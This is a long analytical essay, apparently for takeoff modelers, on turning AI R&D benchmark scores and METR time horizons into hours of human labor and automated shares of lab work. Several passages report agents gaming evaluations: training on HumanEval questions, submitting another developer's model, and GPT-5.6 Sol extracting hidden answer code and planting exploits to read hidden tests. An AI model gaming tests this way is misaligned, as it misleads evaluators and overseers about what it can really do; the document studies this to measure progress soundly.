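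Budgets for time and tokens (the units of text that language models process) have less predictable effects. Rank and colleagues found that agents on PostTrainBench scored roughly 10% to 12% after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to improve up to the ten-hour limit. Many agents finished long before the limit, and agents given 20 hours often stopped before ten. The ten-hour limit is therefore an upper bound on the time an agent used. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8% but used 2.8 times as many tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower at high effort than at medium, possibly because longer runs forced it to compress its record of earlier work more often.

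Two agents with similar scores can also differ greatly in cost. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Opus 4.6 cost about $600 to $750 in fees per run, and GPT-5.2 cost under $35. This twentyfold difference in cost matters much more than two points of score when estimating how many copies a laboratory could afford to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports both cost and accuracy. In its CORE-Bench results for 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost $120 and scored 24.4%, while GPT-5 cost $32 and scored 26.7%.

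### Graders and cheating

Different graders can give the same output different scores. When Claude Opus 4.5 attempted CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code, the automatic grader gave it 78%. Aigazine, a news site, reported that human review raised the score to 95%. Nadgir and colleagues later found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers or questions that no agent could answer. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file without running the study. The errors lower scores and the shortcuts raise them, so an overall score can look plausible even when many individual grades are wrong.

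Benchmarks with open-ended output often use a language model as the grader. PaperBench needs one because it has thousands of requirements, too many to check by hand for every run. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5-mini grades the creative writing and medical advice. A grader may score fluent but wrong answers too high, or unusual but correct ones too low. If the evaluator replaces the grader between two generations of models, the apparent progress includes the effect of the new grader. Regrading a sample of the old outputs with the new grader would show how large that effect is.

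PostTrainBench also uses a language model as a judge to detect cheating, and flagged runs get the base model's score. The judge raised 23 flags against five agents in the later evaluations. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, had 12 flags in 84 runs, mostly for using questions from the coding test HumanEval in its training data. In one case it renamed the functions but kept the same logic and test cases. Kimi K2.5 once submitted the developer's finished model instead of its own. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss some cheating, which inflates the average score, and may flag legitimate runs, which lowers it.

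Stronger agents are better at finding loopholes, so this bias may grow with capability. A rising score could then overstate the rate of progress even if the tasks, scaffold and budget stay the same. Reading a sample of the runs is tedious, but there's no good substitute for it.

### Which benchmark to choose

The most important criterion for estimating a labor equivalent or an automated share is whether the benchmark has human scores at several time budgets. A single human score shows only whether the agent is above or below it. With scores at two and eight hours, one can estimate how long a person would need to match the agent, at least within that range. Of these suites, RE-Bench meets this criterion best. PaperBench compares agents with humans on a subset of papers, and MLE-bench has scores from thousands of competitors but no record of their hours.

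A benchmark also needs room for scores to move in the relevant direction. On RE-Bench, an average of 1.27 leaves little room below the practical ceiling of 1.5, though AutoLab's scale would leave even less. PostTrainBench has more room, since the developers' own models score only 51.1% and an agent could in principle exceed them. A modeler estimating the rate of progress also needs older models that score above the floor. Several models in the first PostTrainBench evaluation were no better than the untrained base models, so a modeler can't tell from their scores how much they differ.

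RE-Bench, PostTrainBench and the speedruns are more relevant to frontier laboratories than Kaggle contests or the reproduction of social-science papers. All three still involve small experiments. Ten hours on one H100 is a convenient amount of compute for a university, but tiny for a company that trains frontier models. Laboratories also have their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists tasks in writing kernels (low-level code for AI chips), training language models, reinforcement learning and building a new compiler. Such tests may be closer to the laboratory's needs, but outsiders cannot rerun them or use them to compare other companies' models.

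Finally, the tasks should be hard to memorize and hard to game. Kaggle competitions, ICML papers and speedrun records are all public, so later models may have seen solutions to them in training. Chan and colleagues investigated this for MLE-bench, but their check on models from 2024 does not cover models trained since. Newer suites reduce the risk for a while. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) cites several from the past year or so, including AIRS-Bench, ResearchGym and InferenceBench. However, new suites have few results from older models unless somebody runs those models on them.

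RE-Bench is the best starting point for estimating today's labor equivalent because it has timed human runs, though the modeler should preferably use results from single attempts with a known cost. PostTrainBench is better for measuring the rate of progress, provided the modeler uses the same base models throughout and gives each AI model a scaffold in which it works well. MLE-bench and PaperBench can help check the direction of a trend. CORE-Bench is still useful for comparing costs and reliability, but a modeler should not use its accuracy scores to estimate how quickly AI is improving.

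## Converting a score into hours of human labor

A labor equivalent expresses a benchmark score in hours of skilled human work, and modelers calculate it in two main ways. If a benchmark gives partial credit and people have attempted its tasks under several time limits, a modeler can find how long a person needs to reach the agent's score. If a run can only succeed or fail, the modeler can instead measure how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, as METR does for its time horizon.

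### Comparing scores over time

Let H(t) be the median human score after t hours of work. The labor equivalent L of an agent's score s is then the time at which the median person reaches the same score:

L = H⁻¹(s)

RE-Bench gives two points on this curve, 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. For scores in between, the modeler has to assume a shape. If human scores rise linearly with time, an agent that scores 0.5 has done the equivalent of about 6.2 hours of human work. If each doubling of the time adds the same amount to the score, the answer is 5.3 hours. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in the calculation.

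Outside the measured range, the estimate in hours depends almost entirely on the assumed shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 1.27 converts to about 15 hours on the straight line and about 38 hours on the logarithmic one. Even 38 hours could be too low, because the median person might run out of ideas before reaching 1.27. A safer claim is only that the model beat about 90% of the human runs. That is a measure of skill, and no formula converts skill into hours of an average engineer's time.

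An agent's labor equivalent also depends on its time limit. In METR's original RE-Bench experiments, the best agents scored higher than the human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had eight. A modeler should therefore calculate a separate labor equivalent for each time limit.

Suppose an agent scores 0.4 after two hours and 0.5 after eight, which are invented numbers with the same pattern. On the logarithmic curve, the first score corresponds to about 4.1 hours of human work and the second to about 5.3. The agent therefore works at about twice the human pace in a two-hour session and about two thirds of the human pace in an eight-hour session. The higher ratio applies if a laboratory can restart the agent on a fresh problem every two hours, and the lower one applies if the work is one long problem.

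It is also better to convert each problem's score separately than to convert the average. An agent may be far ahead of people on one problem and behind on another, and the human curves have different shapes, so the average of seven scores does not correspond to any length of time that a person spent working.

### METR's time horizon

Few benchmarks have human scores at several time limits, but many have tasks that a person can finish, and the time this takes can serve as a measure of difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise on RE-Bench, on a larger METR collection called HCAST and on 66 shorter tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

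According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt each task as quickly as they can, with generally the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the effect of a single very slow attempt. For some tasks without a reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate, and for others the time from a quality check. The agent then makes six independent runs at every task, about 1,000 in total, and reviewers look for cheating.

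Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is 50%. On shorter tasks p is higher, and on longer tasks it is lower. A large β means that the agent goes quickly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer.

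The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate q:

t_q = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the fraction (1 − q) / q is 1/4. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. The two horizons determine the fitted curve, because a modeler who has both can calculate β as ln 4 / ln(h / t₈₀). With only the 50% horizon, the modeler cannot tell how often the agent succeeds on tasks of any other length.

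The 80% horizon is usually closer to what an employer wants from a person working alone, though one failure in five is still a lot. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work by itself. An agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't measure the amount of work an agent can do. METR gives the example of solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people could divide the problems among themselves.

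Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the work. That is the labor equivalent of the whole batch. At 250 working days a year, it averages a little over a day per fix, so the batch is not evidence that Claude has a horizon of years, though a modeler could easily misread it that way.

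A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate to about two thirds, but probably not much higher. If each attempt had been a coin toss, four attempts per task would have solved about 94% of the tasks.

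### Recent values

Recent horizons are long and their intervals are wide. The reports below include METR's on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic quotes METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Reported | 50% horizon | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | METR |
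| Claude Opus 4.6 | February–March 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | None given | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | METR |

The top of the interval is less than five times the bottom for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap almost completely, so these figures are not enough to tell which of the two is better.

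The 80% horizons are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon.

METR changed the evaluation again in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evidence on public models, and described these capabilities in the rest of the title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The values in the table come from the earlier suites. A modeler should not put them on the same trend line as results from the new tasks without first comparing results for models that METR has tested on both.

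### The people behind the hours

The contractors METR times on its tasks are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without any background on it. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that an employee who already knows the project would probably be faster. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster.

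A modeler therefore has to measure the benchmark tasks and the laboratory's work in hours of the same kind of worker. If the laboratory's engineers would finish METR's tasks in half the contractors' time, a horizon of eight contractor hours is four engineer hours. Using eight with the laboratory's time sheets, which record engineer hours, would overstate the agent's horizon by a factor of two.

Leaving out failed attempts causes an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, but the people who would have needed the longest are the most likely to give up, so hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis is pseudonymous, and its author used AI for practically all the code.

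The same analysis also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time barely changed, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, however, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility.

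### Too few long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually doesn't. When an agent completes nearly everything, a few long tasks determine where the curve falls to 50%, so one more success or failure among them can move the horizon by hours.

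The long tasks are also the worst measured. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the estimates of how long they take humans are more often guesses, and she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used until November 2026. A modeler can still use a result above that limit as evidence that the horizon is long, but can't rely on a difference between 20 and 40 hours.

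Changing the tasks can change the estimated time horizons of even old models. When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its task suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but a modeler who compared GPT-5's horizon on the old suite with a newer model's on the new one would have mistaken part of that 55% for progress.

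The logistic curve has a problem at the short end too. It assumes that multiplying the human time by ten always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely got harder for AI. Outside that range, the relation was close to a straight line.

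Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The standard formula may give the wrong success rate for a laboratory's short tasks. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show how well the curve fits.

### The cost of an hour

Neither method takes into account what the agent costs. METR limits the tokens and time for each run and checks that the agent had enough, but the horizon does not show whether a person would have been cheaper. For a takeoff model this matters, because a laboratory only replaces labor on a large scale if it can afford to. The point at which the agent and the person cost the same is called cost parity, and one can write it as

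(c + r) / p = w × t

where c is the cost of one attempt, r is the cost of checking it, p is the probability of success, w is the cost of an hour of human work and t is the number of hours a person would need. Dividing by p accounts for the failed attempts that the laboratory also has to pay for.

Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and a task takes eight hours. If an agent's attempt costs $300, checking it costs $100, and the agent succeeds half the time, each success costs $800, the same as the engineer. An agent that succeeded equally often but needed $1,000 of computing power per attempt would have the same 50% horizon on a benchmark without a cost limit, but would save the laboratory no money on this task. It might still save time, which could be worth paying for.

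The formula assumes that a model that fails a task can succeed on a later attempt. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks, and no number of attempts would have reached parity on those. Checking can also cost much more than $100 when there is no automatic test and an engineer has to read the code.

### What counts as success

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on a single scoring rule. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

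METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

- With cheating counted as failure, METR's standard rule, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- With the cheating runs left out, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

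For a labor equivalent, counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three rules. A laboratory that asks for a working program and gets one that only fools the tests still needs somebody to write the program. However, this rule can underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones, which nobody knows. The best solution is to fix the tasks to prevent cheating and run them again.

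### Performance ratios and labor ratios

Some results seem to need no conversion because they are already ratios. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

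Dividing 52 by 4 gives the ratio between the speeds of the two programs, which is 13. This would mean that Mythos Preview did 13 times as much work as the researcher, or 52 to 104 hours, only if every additional unit of speedup took a person equally long, and there is no reason to expect that.

Speedups multiply, so a logarithmic scale is more natural. A 52-fold speedup equals about 2.85 successive fourfold speedups. If each took four to eight hours, a person would need 11 to 23 hours in total, far less than the first estimate. But this could be much too low, because engineers normally find the easy improvements first and each further one tends to take longer. A person might need weeks to reach a 52-fold speedup, or might never reach it.

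The human data show only that Mythos Preview's result would take a skilled researcher more than four to eight hours. To estimate how much more, researchers would need to let people continue well past a speedup of 4 times and record when they reached each speedup. Opus 4's result is easier to convert because it lies below the human reference point. On the logarithmic scale, its speedup of 3 times corresponds to about three to six hours of human labor.

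Claude achieved the speedup of 52 times on starting code that left a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have presumably already optimized Anthropic's real training code, so the result doesn't mean that the company trains models 52 times faster. The test does show that Claude is extremely good at this type of optimization, which is why Anthropic calls it superhuman at this part of the research workflow.

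Another Anthropic experiment has the same problem. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents' score was 4.2 times as high, but nobody measured how long the researchers would have needed to reach 97%, so the experiment shows only that the agents' result was worth more than two researcher-weeks of labor. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

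### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. An agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. The ratio of 5 between them is similar to that for Mythos Preview. The steepness is therefore ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86, and the agent's success rate on a task that takes a person t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / 8)^0.86)

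The laboratory's engineers spend 30% of their hours on tasks that take 1 hour, 40% on tasks that take 8 hours and 30% on tasks that take 64 hours. Real tasks vary more in length, but three lengths are enough to show the method.

| Task length | Share of engineering hours | Success rate | Hours in tasks the agent completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 40% | 50% | 20% |
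| 64 hours | 30% | 14% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

The agent would complete tasks that account for 50% of the engineering hours. In 100 hours of work there are 30 one-hour tasks, five 8-hour tasks and, on average, about half of a 64-hour task. Counted by number, the agent would complete about 80% of these tasks, nearly all of them short. A laboratory could therefore truthfully announce that AI completes 80% of its engineering tasks even though half of the engineering hours remain. Takeoff models should use the hour-weighted figure because they depend on how much labor AI can replace.

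The share changes proportionally less than the horizon. If the human times were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true horizon could be from 3.5 to 18.4 hours, and the share would be between 38% and 62%. How cheating is counted can matter more. With GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons and the same steepness, the share would be 55% if cheating counted as failure, 80% if the cheating runs were left out, and 91% if cheating counted as success.

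The agent's share also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If the engineers could split every 64-hour task into independent 8-hour pieces, the share would rise from 50% to about 61%, before subtracting the time spent splitting the tasks and combining the results. METR deliberately chooses tasks that people cannot easily split, so a modeler should classify the laboratory's tasks the same way, counting a month-long project of 20 unrelated one-day jobs as 20 one-day tasks.

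All of these figures assume that the agent does as well on the laboratory's tasks as on benchmark tasks of the same length, which may be optimistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 35% on the company's own four- to eight-hour research tasks in October 2026.

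## Correcting for the differences between benchmark tasks and research work

The worked example's 50% automated share is probably too high for a real laboratory, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes research difficult.

### How the tasks differ

The difference with the widest effects is that every benchmark task has a scoring function, a rule that turns the result into a score. This helps AI in two ways. First, AI companies can train models on tasks with automatic scores, so models get far more practice at this kind of work. Second, an agent that can measure its own result can keep making changes and undo the ones that don't help. A researcher deciding whether an odd training curve matters has no such score to check.

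Benchmark codebases are also small. An agent can read a few thousand lines of code before changing any of them. In a large codebase, it has to work out which files matter, and a change may break a file it never opened. One of the milestones Lifland and Jurkovic define requires an agent to change up to 10,000 lines in files totaling up to 20,000, and the next requires changes to more than 20,000 lines in files totaling more than 500,000.

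Benchmark tasks require little background knowledge because the instructions have to contain everything an agent needs. Otherwise, a failure wouldn't be evidence about its ability. In a lab, some of the information needed for a task is in old messages or in the memory of a colleague who tried the same idea. A model may also lack skills specific to frontier AI development, but Lifland and Jurkovic expect this to be a small obstacle because fine-tuning a model for a particular use usually doesn't take long.

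Benchmarks give quick feedback. For example, an agent on PostTrainBench can train and test a small model several times in ten hours. When an experiment takes a week and a large part of a company's chips, an agent can't try everything and has to choose well the first time. Sometimes there is no feedback at all, so Lifland and Jurkovic include a milestone at which the agent has no unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as intended) and only a vague description of what the project should deliver.

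Benchmark tasks are separate from one another, whereas a laboratory's training, experiment and analysis pipelines are connected. If an agent changes the format in which the training pipeline saves its results, the analysis code may stop working or, worse, keep running and produce wrong numbers.

Finally, the benchmark's designers have already chosen the research question. A laboratory has more ideas than compute, so it must choose which to test, and testing a bad idea wastes compute even if the code is perfect. Choosing well takes research taste rather than coding skill, so a modeler estimating the automated share of coding should leave this difference out of the correction and account for it later, in the research uplift.

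Kwa and colleagues examined several of these differences together by rating the tasks in METR's original time-horizon data for "messiness", meaning features that make real work less orderly than a test. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. If the same holds for research work, a modeler could get the right rate of progress from a benchmark even if it gave the wrong level. However, even METR's messier tasks were tidy compared with a real research project.

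### Passing code and usable code

The easiest difference to measure is between passing an automatic test and producing code that people would use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two on the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR graded the agent with the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and kept those tests hidden from the agent.

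The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that a maintainer could merge (add to the project) without further work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or data types, and one did not implement the core function correctly.

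A submission that nobody can merge may still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. METR's own staff made these estimates, not the maintainers, and METR describes them as very rough. Both projects are mature and have high standards for documentation and testing, which a researcher's one-off script does not need to meet.

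In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches (proposed changes to code) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

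Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic grading, compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke other parts of the code or did not solve the problem. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so a factor measured on one codebase may be quite wrong for another.

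The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after getting comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on the models' abilities. But the study also favored AI, because the maintainers ignored missing tests and the human-written solutions to these issues changed only about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the fraction of usable patches may be higher today.

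Automatic tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review) to check one particular solution, and that such tests can reject other valid ones. A complete correction allows for both errors:

usable rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the pass rate, a is the fraction of passing work that is usable, and b is the fraction of failing work that is usable. METR's maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue, or 3.7%. If p and a are both 50% and b is 3.7%, the usable rate is 27% instead of 25%. METR did not choose these patches at random, but on this benchmark the tests seem to let through far more bad work than they reject good work.

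### Research questions without a scoring function

Research questions often do not describe what a good answer would look like, whereas a software issue describes what the code should do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on two such research questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was to design a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The papers were not public when the experiments ran, so the agents could not have memorized the answers or looked them up.

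Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 in credits for running the model, additional GPU credits, and internet access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had no such trouble with the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced finished documents. They overcame every technical obstacle themselves except a bug in the scaffold, which people had to fix. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

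Most of the failures came from poor judgment. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' early ideas, but rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

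Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold to check whether the first scaffold was at fault. The new agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it still ran experiments that were too small to settle the question. It also spent the whole $3,000 in a little over two days, most of it before it started scaling up a candidate solution.

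Two rejected papers are weak evidence about how often agents would succeed. An agent that produced an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the papers were not close to acceptance, and the agents' logs show the same mistakes in every run.

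For a takeoff model, the experiment is better evidence about research taste than about coding. A modeler who counted the two rejections as a 0% success rate at coding would ignore all the engineering the agents completed. The results don't show how much of a laboratory's progress depends on open-ended questions like these. If most progress comes from improving results on well-defined measures, poor judgment about research design may matter less than the rejections suggest.

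### Why one correction factor is not enough

For some kinds of work, METR's time horizon is too short. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He thinks a factor of well over 100 is plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4.

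The scoring function is again the reason. On such a task, an agent can write its own tests and then improve its program for a very long time until it passes them. Mistakes matter less because the tests eventually reveal them. Greenblatt ran his own scaffold on two software projects that he thought would take people three to 30 years of labor. He judged that the agents completed three to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was low quality. On a machine-learning task that people had already optimized well, the agents made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas.

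These are Greenblatt's own judgments about tasks he does not identify, so nobody else can check them. He also thinks that little of today's AI research falls into this category. It includes writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification and building a simple internal tool, but not speeding up a full-scale training run, because checking the result requires expensive experiments. He thinks the 50% horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite.

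The same model could therefore have a 50% horizon 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of work than on another. In the worked example, multiplying the horizon by 20 would raise the automated share from 50% to 87%, while dividing it by two to three would lower the share to between 34% and 40%. A random sample of a company's tasks already includes easily checked ones, so applying the longer horizon to a laboratory's easily checked tasks and the shorter one to everything else would count the easily checked tasks twice. To split the tasks this way, a modeler would have to estimate the shorter horizon from the remaining tasks alone.

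Real tasks are a better basis for the correction than any benchmark, and OpenAI has published data on tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose in several groups. However, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the agent in the worked example needed help that often, it would complete fewer than 25% of its 8-hour tasks without help, instead of 50%.

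OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and these are probably the hardest to check. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they avoid tasks they expect to go badly, the success rate will be higher than for all research work. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced, so they still did very little of the choosing.

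Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), doubts that AI is close to runaway self-improvement. His reading of OpenAI's data reportedly puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks near 15 minutes. OpenAI does not state an 80% horizon in its text, so the figure is Naam's interpretation, not a measurement comparable to METR's.

A horizon of 15 minutes can be compatible with Greenblatt's factor of two or three, although it sounds much worse. Suppose the agent in the worked example has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on the laboratory's tasks, instead of 1.6 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as before, its 50% horizon is 75 minutes and the automated share is 24%. If its success rate falls more gradually, its 50% horizon could be 3.2 hours, which is 2.5 times shorter than on the benchmark, and the share would be 40%. The automated share therefore can't be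 determined from the 80% horizon alone.

There is clearer disagreement about whether the difference is growing. Greenblatt wrote earlier in 2026 that the factor of two or three for company tasks did not seem to be growing rapidly. Naam argues in a later post that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. METR's maintainer data can't settle this. Maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that had set records when they came out. A modeler should therefore run at least one forecast in which the correction grows over time.

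### Three ways to correct

A modeler can discount the success rate, shorten the time horizon or add separate gaps to the forecast. Discounting is the simplest. If some work passes the tests but isn't usable, the corrected share is

f = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ × aᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of hours in tasks of length i, pᵢ is the agent's success rate on those tasks, and aᵢ is the fraction of its successful work that is usable. In the worked example, if half of the passing work is usable at every length, the automated share falls from 50% to 25%. Nobody has measured that fraction for 64-hour tasks, but it hardly matters here. The agent seldom completes such tasks, so even if none of that work were usable, the share would still be 23%.

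This method works well for estimating the automated share today if the people who would use the output have judged a sample of it. It works badly for forecasting because a fixed discount of one half would keep the automated share from ever exceeding 50%, even if the agent passed every test. The modeler must let the usable fraction rise as models improve and justify the rate chosen.

Shortening the horizon avoids this ceiling. In the worked example, cutting the 50% horizon by a factor of six, from 8 hours to 80 minutes, also gives a share of 25% but changes which tasks the agent completes.

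| Task length | Share of hours | Success on the benchmark | With the success rate halved | With the horizon cut to 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 86% | 43% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 40% | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| 64 hours | 30% | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| Automated share | | 50% | 25% | 25% |

A shorter horizon is the better choice if problems in real work accumulate, such as small misunderstandings that nobody corrects, because long tasks then suffer more than short ones. A discount better represents problems like missing documentation, which can make a 20-minute patch as unusable as a four-hour one. Ideally, the modeler would test the agent on real tasks of several lengths to see which pattern appears.

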